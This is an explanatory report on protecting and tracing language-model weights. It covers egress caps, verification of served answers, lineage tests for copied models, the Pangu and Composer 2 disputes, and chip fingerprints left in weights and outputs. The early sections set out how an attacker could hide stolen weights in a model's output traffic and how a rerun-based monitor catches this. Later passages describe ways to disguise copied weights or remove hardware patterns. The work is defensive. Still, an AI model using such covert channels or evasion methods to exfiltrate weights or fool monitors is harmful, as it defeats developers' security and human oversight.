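A one-terabyte file contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it leaves in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 93 days. A thief can shorten the wait by quantising the model first:

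| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte (500 billion weights at 16 bits) | The same model at 4 bits (250 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The cap gives the security team time to notice a transfer. If they discover it after ten days at one megabit per second, about 108 gigabytes have left, or 11 percent of the one-terabyte file. The cap must apply to the combined outgoing traffic of all machines, because ten servers each allowed one megabit per second could together send out the whole file in about nine days.

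Anthropic says it limits the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights. This works against hackers and employees who don't control the network. It doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and when a deployer runs the model on its own premises, the deployer sets the limits.

### Checking the model's answers

A tight cap can't apply to a popular model's answers, because the service has to send them to users. A 2025 study of this problem estimated that a large service outputs around one terabyte a day. An attacker who controlled the servers could in theory hide parts of the weights in that traffic.

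The researchers' defence relies on the fact that a model's answers are almost reproducible. A model picks each token partly at random, but a number called the seed fixes the random choices. The check works as follows:

1. The service logs each request, its answer and the seed.
2. A separate, trusted computer takes a small random sample of the log and runs the same model on the same requests with the same seeds.
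3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to send it, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.
4. It flags answers that contain tokens an honest server would hardly ever have sent.

In the researchers' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched on the rerun, even with different GPUs and software. Most of the others were one of a few close alternatives, which leaves little room for hidden data. The researchers calculate that, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent, an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5 percent of the traffic undetected. An attacker who could otherwise steal one terabyte a day could then steal at most 5 gigabytes, so a terabyte would take at least 200 days. This limit assumes a very well-informed attacker, and a real one would probably steal less.

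The check takes little compute because the trusted computer can process a finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token. The researchers estimate that one checking GPU would be enough for about 200,000 GPUs serving customers. As with chip inspections, if 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

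The service has to protect both the checking computer and the log, since an attacker who could edit the recorded seeds could make false answers look genuine. Software that makes every calculation exactly repeatable would make it impossible to hide data, but it currently adds about 60 percent to the cost of running the model.

### How a lineage test works

A hash can't identify a stolen copy that the thief has altered, and the thief may have removed any inserted mark. A lineage test uses the ordinary weights instead.

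The test works because training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The units in a layer start out interchangeable in the design, so the random starting values determine what each one ends up doing. If two developers train the same design on the same data, their units will end up in unrelated orders. Fine-tuning changes each unit slightly but doesn't reorder them.

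Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a test for two models of the same design:

1. Take the same layer from both models, with one row of weights per hidden unit.
2. Measure how similar each row in one model is to each row in the other.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Compare the unit numbers. If one model descends from the other, unit 17 should usually pair with unit 17. If the models are independent, every possible pairing is equally likely.
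5. Calculate the rank correlation r between the two sets of unit numbers and convert it to a p-value.
6. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The p-value is the probability that independent models would agree at least this well by chance. For a layer with h units, the examiner gets it by comparing

t = r × √((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

with a standard statistical table. A Llama model with 7 billion weights has 11,008 units in each of these layers. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 then gives t = 10.5, which independent models would reach less than once in 10^25 comparisons.

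An examiner can also get a p-value by shuffling the order of one model's units. The order doesn't affect the model's answers, so the examiner can shuffle the units 99 times and measure the similarity to the other model each time. If the original order gives a better match than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 100. More shuffles allow smaller p-values but take more computation.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, their weight-based test gave a p-value below about 10^-308, too small for the computer to represent. The test also confirmed that the leaked Miqu model shares its origin with Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

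The control experiment used two models trained on the same data with different random starts. Four tests, each run at four stages of training, gave 16 p-values between 0.027 and 0.93. Only one was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce in 16 tries, so sharing training data did not make the models look related.

A match doesn't show who copied whom. Either model could descend from the other, or both could descend from a third.

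### What survives later changes

These tests can still identify a model's origin after ordinary further training. Llemma, one of the Llama 2 descendants, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself received. Compressed copies also remain similar enough to the original to be identified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) measured a similarity of 0.998 between a Mistral model and its 4-bit copy, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

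Adding random noise to copied weights ruins the model before it hides their origin. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) compare models' embedding tables. When they added noise as large as the weights themselves, a small Qwen model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50 to 27 percent, where guessing gives 25, but the alignment score for the embedding tables was still 99.8 percent of its maximum.

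Reordering the hidden units disguises a copy much better. It takes almost no effort and defeats the exact test above, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test. Each unit in these layers multiplies two signals, so a copier who reorders the weights behind one signal must reorder those behind the other in the same way. The examiner pairs the two models' units twice, once using each signal, and checks whether the pairings agree. The test works on models of different designs and can show which layers someone reused. It even detected layers that the researchers had retrained from scratch to imitate the originals.

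The second test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. But nobody can list every way to disguise copied weights, and researchers have published attacks on other tests that once seemed robust.

### SeedPrints, Cisco's kit and modelDNA

A model's random starting weights make it more likely to produce some tokens than others, and traces of these biases remain after training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) looks for these traces by feeding the same random inputs to the two models being compared. It selects the outputs that both models score lowest, then checks whether the two models' scores for those outputs rise and fall together from one input to the next.

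The traces are faint. In one test, the average correlation between a trained model and its untrained starting point was only about 0.006, though still above the level expected by chance. With a threshold of p < 0.01, Tong and colleagues recognised all five of the Llama 2 descendants they compared with the original, including one trained on a further 500 billion tokens. By design, this threshold wrongly matches about one unrelated pair in 100.

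Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit is easier for a company to use, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. The kit first compares two models' designs and reportedly classes the models as related if their design specifications are identical. If this comparison is inconclusive, it combines five measurements of the weights into a score between 0 and 1. Relying on identical specifications is risky because independent developers often reuse a published design, although in Cisco's tests the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from an independent imitation called open_llama.

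Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, with a threshold of 0.70. It reports a precision of 98.1 percent and a recall of 94.6 percent, which works out at 52 related pairs found, three missed and one unrelated pair wrongly matched. One error in 56 is a false-accusation rate of 1.8 percent, but with so few pairs the true rate could be close to 10 percent. At 1.8 percent, checking one model against Cisco's database of about 150 base models would produce two or three false matches. (Cisco included deliberately difficult pairs, so everyday results may be better.)

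Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy, so the tool gives no firm verdict when the evidence is middling. It downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model. For one merge with published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent, it estimated 37, 35 and 29.

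| Test | What the examiner needs | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched | Related pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' exact test | Weights of two models with the same design | As rare as the chosen threshold | 0 of 69 |
| SeedPrints | Weights, and a computer to run them | 1 in 100, by design | 0 of 5 Llama 2 descendants |
| Cisco's kit | Weights | 1 of 56 | 3 of 55 |
| modelDNA | A sample of the weights | 0 of 107 | 0 of 13 |

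modelDNA made no mistakes on 107 pairs, but a tool with a true error rate of almost 3 percent could do the same. The count also excludes two awkward cases. One is SOLAR, whose makers stacked layers from Mistral 7B to get 48 layers instead of 32. modelDNA found no match between the two models, but Zhang and Goldstein did, and worked out that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. A producer who suspects a copy with a different number of layers should therefore choose a test that compares individual layers.

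### Tests that use only a model's answers

If the suspect model runs behind a paid service, outsiders can't compare its weights. Liu and colleagues list testing the model's behaviour as the option in this case, but such tests are much weaker than comparing weights.

*TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens to which two models assign the highest probability after the same prompts. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair about 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is good enough to choose which models to investigate, but far too weak to support an accusation. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with a simpler comparison of outputs, in which Code Llama differed more from Llama 2, the model it descends from, than some unrelated models did.

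Rare knowledge can be stronger evidence of copying. In 2024, people who suspected that Llama3-V's developers had copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 asked Llama3-V to read ancient Chinese inscriptions on oracle bones. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 could do this, but few other models can. Zhang and Goldstein consider the approach useful in that case but warn that it depends heavily on the choice of questions. They also cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

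### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also send prompts to someone else's model and train a new model to imitate the answers, a practice called distillation. The new model starts from its own random weights, and training adjusts them without copying any of the original's. Its hidden units keep the order set by that random start, so a lineage test correctly finds no relationship. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent by definition, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation.

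Some benchmarks include "distilled" models that lineage tests detect. This can happen when a developer copies existing weights and then trains the copy on a larger model's answers. The test detects the copied weights and would give the same result if the developer had used other training data.

Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, because a model can also pick up another model's habits from text on the web. The original model's producer may have better evidence in its own records, such as logs of a group of accounts sending millions of systematic prompts. Those records would support a claim that someone broke the terms of service, but not a claim that they stole the weights.

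### Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei expanded the smaller model into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

For each layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. It measured how closely one model's curves followed another's. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also found similar curves in known cases of copying, including a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had expanded into a mixture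 of experts.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, and that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips.

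A correlation of 0.927 does not prove copying, because each curve has only one point per layer, and two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layers will correlate strongly whatever their origin. The paper calls for a "high correlation" but sets no threshold in advance. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9.

Later tests of the method gave mixed results. On a benchmark of 58 public models, Tong and colleagues found that it separated related from unrelated models almost perfectly. But when they trained two unrelated models further on the same children's stories, the method gave them a correlation of 0.950, higher than Pangu's. A true descendant that they had trained further on computer code scored only 0.489. These were small 12-layer models, and HonestAGI had warned that its method might fail below a billion weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to Pangu.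 *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which covers models with 7 and 14 billion weights, also criticizes the method for giving high scores to models of independent origin.

HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Pangu's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (Zhang, 2025). This is good evidence that Huawei used some of the Qwen team's code, and Huawei said it had drawn on other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). But a developer can train a model from random weights using another company's code, so the notice is weak evidence of where Pangu's weights came from.

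The published correlation therefore justified an investigation, but neither it nor Huawei's denial settled whether copying had occurred. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu as a model of "unclear origin". Anyone with both sets of weights can run a stronger test, as long as the test can compare models of different designs.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

The origin of Composer 2 is much clearer, mainly because the companies involved confirmed it. When Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot.

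Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Outsiders could use Composer 2 only as a service, so they could not test its weights. References to another model's name justify investigation but don't prove that weights were copied, since a model can learn a name from its training data.

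Cursor then confirmed the connection. Its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch announcement had been a mistake, according to The Decoder. Moonshot said in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the cloud firm Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Even a perfectly accurate lineage test could not have distinguished this partnership from theft, because it would have shown only that the weights were related.

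Cursor employee Lee Robinson also said that about a quarter of the work came from the base model. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, and eWeek as a quarter of the computing behind the final model. If Cursor continued training from Kimi's weights, all of the final model's weights derive from Kimi's, not just a quarter of them, however much computing Cursor added. Cursor built its next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi weights and spent 85 percent of the total computing on its own training, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026).

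### A standard of proof

An examiner should choose the test and the threshold before looking at the suspect model. Otherwise, the examiner can easily try several measurements and report the one that looks worst for the accused. Zhang and Goldstein set their threshold from theory, without adjusting it to pairs of models whose relationship they already knew.

The examiner needs controls, which are models whose history is known. Some should be unrelated to the producer's model but as similar to it as possible, with the same design, the same tokenizer or much the same training data. Others should be true descendants that have been trained much further, to show whether the test would miss a copy. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about Pangu's score of 0.927 for days until someone showed it alongside the scores of unrelated pairs.

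Several lineage tests compare models' internal signals using a similarity score called CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that unrelated signals scored 0.976 with 200 test inputs and 8,192 numbers per input. REEF, a well-known lineage test, also uses 200 inputs. A corrected formula removes this upward bias, but an examiner who had never tried the score on unrelated models wouldn't know the correction was needed.

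The threshold also has to account for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of a false match by that number. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so scanning all of them at the uncorrected SeedPrints threshold of 0.01 would wrongly match about 29,000. Correcting for even ten comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.001, and the Llama 2 descendant trained on 500 billion extra tokens, which had a p-value of 0.002, would no longer count as a match.

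Comparisons can also hide inside a single test. Zhang and Goldstein look for the reordering that best aligns two models, so they multiply their p-value by the number of possible orders:

p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

where n is the number of columns in the embedding table and c is the alignment score. They tried this on a Qwen model with n = 896 after replacing its tokenizer and retraining it. Early in the retraining, c was 94.5. For one particular order, the chance of such a score is about 10^-1939, which looks overwhelming. But there are about 10^2258 possible orders, so the corrected result isn't significant at all. By the end, c had risen to 325.9, and the corrected p-value was about 10^-20,806.

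A court shouldn't find a probability below 10^-20 more convincing than one of 10^-20, as Tong and colleagues point out about their own results. Someone mixing up two files is far more likely than either, so there is good reason to have a second team repeat the work. That team should download the weights itself, check the hashes, run the published code, and then try a test that relies on a different property of the weights.

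The accused developer can help by handing over its training logs and early saved versions of the model. A model trained from scratch begins with random weights and answers badly for some time. An examiner can check whether the saved versions show this and whether each one is related to the next.

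## Reading the hardware from the weights

The random starting weights that help an examiner recognise a copied model can also reveal what kind of chip generated them. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which uses these weights to look for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those chips need a US licence for export to China. The study identifies a Blackwell pattern in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's older Hopper chips. US officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence.

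### How a GPU leaves a pattern

PyTorch, the most widely used training software, computes a model's starting weights from a seed, using a generator called Philox. The same seed always produces the same sequences of numbers. A GPU splits this work among many threads, and each thread places its numbers at regular intervals through the weights. The interval equals the total number of threads, which depends on how many processing units the GPU has.

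Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, the first worker's numbers land at positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 workers share it, the same numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81. Filling in both arrangements at these positions gives:

| Position in the weights | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
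|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 81 | Worker 33, second number | Worker 1, third number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The first 40 positions are the same either way, so the two arrangements can't be distinguished from a short list of weights. The same limit applies to real chips. Hopper chips have 132 processing units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. At 2,048 threads per unit, an H100 splits a large job 270,336 ways and a B300 splits it 303,104 ways, so distinguishing them requires a block of more than 270,336 weights.

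Training changes most of a model's starting weights. But a model may have rows of weights for tokens that never occur in its training data, and those rows can remain unchanged. Other weights keep a weaker resemblance to their starting values, and Tong and colleagues use similar lasting traces to test lineage.

DePue searched for the seed and layout that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the result on weights he had kept out of the search. For a few models, he also ran unmodified PyTorch with the recovered seed on a real chip.

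### The search and the physical tests

The search covered roughly six trillion combinations of seed and layout. With that many tries, luck alone should produce a match about 7 standard deviations above the average, and DePue used a statistical model to estimate that the best accidental match would be near 8. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385, so luck isn't a realistic explanation.

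The clearest physical test, described in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), used 469 rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. Another 16 rows correlated highly with the B300's values, and training had partly changed the remaining eight.

For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, but the B300 failed to reproduce them. DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, and changing it by one broke the matches. DePue also rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes that match as a very high correlation, which is weaker than bit-for-bit agreement.

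| Model | Developer | Processing units | Matching Nvidia chips | Tested on a real Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 148 | B200 or B300 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 148 | B200 or B300 | No |
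| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No |

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the public announcement in every case, according to the study as quoted in Mahadik's *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*. This is encouraging, but a method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts. More test cases may be hard to find. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face's audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, found that few developers disclose the hardware they trained on.

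The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun have the Hopper pattern. That pattern is weak evidence of diversion because the H100, the H200 and the H800 (a version Nvidia made for China) all share it, and the United States now licenses some H200 sales to China. A Blackwell pattern is stronger evidence because nobody has reported a US licence to export those chips to any of the four companies.

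### What a Blackwell match leaves open

The pattern identifies the chip that created the starting values. A developer could create them on one machine and train the model on another, so DePue writes that the evidence "supports, without proving" that Blackwell chips also did the training. The 24 disclosed cases make this inference more plausible, because the pattern matched the developer's announced hardware every time. However, a developer hiding restricted chips might behave differently from one that publishes its hardware.

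A model can also inherit the pattern from the model it was built on. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models represent at most five training runs from scratch. Anyone who fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a gaming card would get a model with the same Blackwell pattern. One model can also have two patterns, as with Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot built on Hopper-era weights but which has a small part that matches the B200 or B300. An examiner therefore needs to establish a model's lineage before drawing conclusions about its developer's chips.

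The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre. All six models came out before the US rule of November 2026 restricted large rentals abroad, so the developers may have used the chips lawfully. White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had both acquired GB300 servers and used GB300s in Thailand. DePue's result for Kimi K3 is consistent with either allegation.

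Paperwork can provide the missing location. Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* reports that loan documents revealed a GB200 server at the same Shanghai data centre as the Gigabyte rack. The documents show where the server was, but don't identify any model trained on it. To trace a model to diverted chips, an investigator would need both kinds of evidence and something to connect them, such as job logs.

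DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much less certain than the matches. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that DePue puts the total for the five largest training runs at about 12,000 Blackwell GPUs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. Kimi K3 accounts for 4,500 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 3,000. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he estimates 1,000 to 1,500 GPUs running for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 GPUs.

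These figures assume that Blackwell chips did all the training, and the V4-Flash estimate also assumes that they ran at 35 percent of their rated speed. At 20 percent, the same job would need 75 percent more chips. Even if the total is right, it can't help much with estimates of smuggling. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 12,000 Blackwell GPUs equal 30,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 5 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling through 2025. The developers may also have rented some or all of the chips.

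### Could the chips have been AMD's?

AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, but its owner can configure it to use fewer. DePue reproduced both Blackwell layouts on a real MI300X by setting it to use 148 and then 152 units.

DePue could rule AMD out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some calculations differently. The two companies' hardware would give different answers for 377 of the surviving values. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't make this distinction for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely for them because every chip that created the starting values would have needed the same unusual setting.

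This argument is stronger for MiniMax-M3, with its 148 units, than for the other four. Since 152 is half of 304, a developer who split each MI300X into two equal parts might get 152 units without any unusual setting, although there is little reason to split chips for a large training run. AMD is also a more realistic possibility for Ant than for most developers. Chen's *Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough powered by Chinese chips* reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg in March 2025 that Ant was relying mostly on AMD and Chinese chips for its latest models. Those models came before Ling-3.1-flash.

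Even if developers used AMD chips to create some of these models, export controls would still be relevant. The United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

### Replication and replies

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he hasn't named them. He has published code, and offers reviewers the scripts and test outputs on request. According to Soha, the public code had data for only five models on November 14, and these did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs by then.

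Repeating the main test should be fairly easy, because the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash are public and a researcher can rent a B300. Until somebody does, the bit-for-bit match is a precise claim from a single team. The Vanguard found no comment from the companies on the study. When Reuters reported a US official's similar allegation against DeepSeek in early 2026, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond.

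### How developers could avoid leaving the pattern

A developer who knows about the method can easily avoid it. If a CPU creates the starting values, PyTorch uses a different random number generator, and the weights don't reflect the GPU's layout. The developer could also create the values on an H100 and move them to Blackwell chips for training. Before publishing a model, it could delete the unused rows or fill them with new random numbers, though the weaker traces elsewhere might remain.

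A developer could also fake the pattern by generating layouts in software, as DePue's search did, and giving a model trained on Blackwell chips a Hopper pattern. Future Hopper matches will therefore be weaker evidence than those from before November 2026, when developers had less reason to think about the pattern.

DeepSeek may have tried to remove such evidence. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the US official expected the company to remove technical signs of American chips from its next model before release. If DeepSeek did so, it missed the rows in V4-Flash. DePue found no recognisable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but a change of software could explain that as easily as deliberate removal. DeepSeek can't remove the evidence from models it has already released, because other people have copies.

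The method also fails for any model whose weights stay private, which includes most of the leading American models. For these, an outsider can examine only the model's answers.

### Identifying the hardware behind an answer

A model's answers can reveal what kind of GPU is running it, regardless of what chip it was trained on. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

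A language model performs so many calculations that these differences occasionally change a word. The researchers asked a Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38 percent on one system with an A100, and 50 and 56 percent on two systems with H100s and different software.

They built 30 systems from four serving programs, six implementations of attention (a central step in a language model's calculations) and three GPU types: the H100, the A100 and the smaller L4. They then sent each system four kinds of prompt. Some asked the model to recall a rare string of characters or answer a close yes-or-no question, while others asked it to find a number in a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times. A classifier learned which patterns of answers came from which system. Its average accuracy across three small models was:

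| Temperature | Serving program | Attention implementation | GPU type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 71% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 58% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 46% | 58% |
| Guessing | 25% | 17% | 33% |

At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough. But the perfect score came from an easy test, because the classifier only had to match each system to answers it had already recorded from that system. When the researchers changed the batch size (the number of requests a system handles together), accuracy for GPU type fell to between 68 and 97 percent, depending on the model. Training the classifier at one temperature above zero and testing it at another reduced accuracy to between 34 and 42 percent, barely better than guessing.

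An outsider also needs to know the model and any hidden instructions the service gives it, and must build reference systems. That is practical for open models on common software, but probably not for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Wimbauer and colleagues didn't test any Blackwell chips, so anyone checking whether a Chinese service uses them would first have to collect answers from Blackwell systems running the same software.

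The method is better suited to checking a declaration. Suppose the operator of a data centre in Johor says that it serves an open model on H100s. An inspector could run the same model and software on an H100, send both systems the same prompts at temperature zero, and ask the operator to explain any consistent difference. A match would support the declared GPU type, but it wouldn't show whether the H100s were smuggled or how many there were. As with tests of a model's identity, an operator who recognised the prompts could also cheat, in this case by sending them to a few H100s.

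An inspector with access to the operator's logs could run a stricter check. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes tests of dozens of setups, nearly all of which gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the settings stayed the same. If the operator recorded its settings and the batch size for each request, the inspector could rerun a random sample of real requests on the declared type of chip and expect identical results. The operator couldn't prepare by recognising test prompts, because the inspector would choose the sample after the requests had run. But the check would still miss chips that handle only unlogged work.
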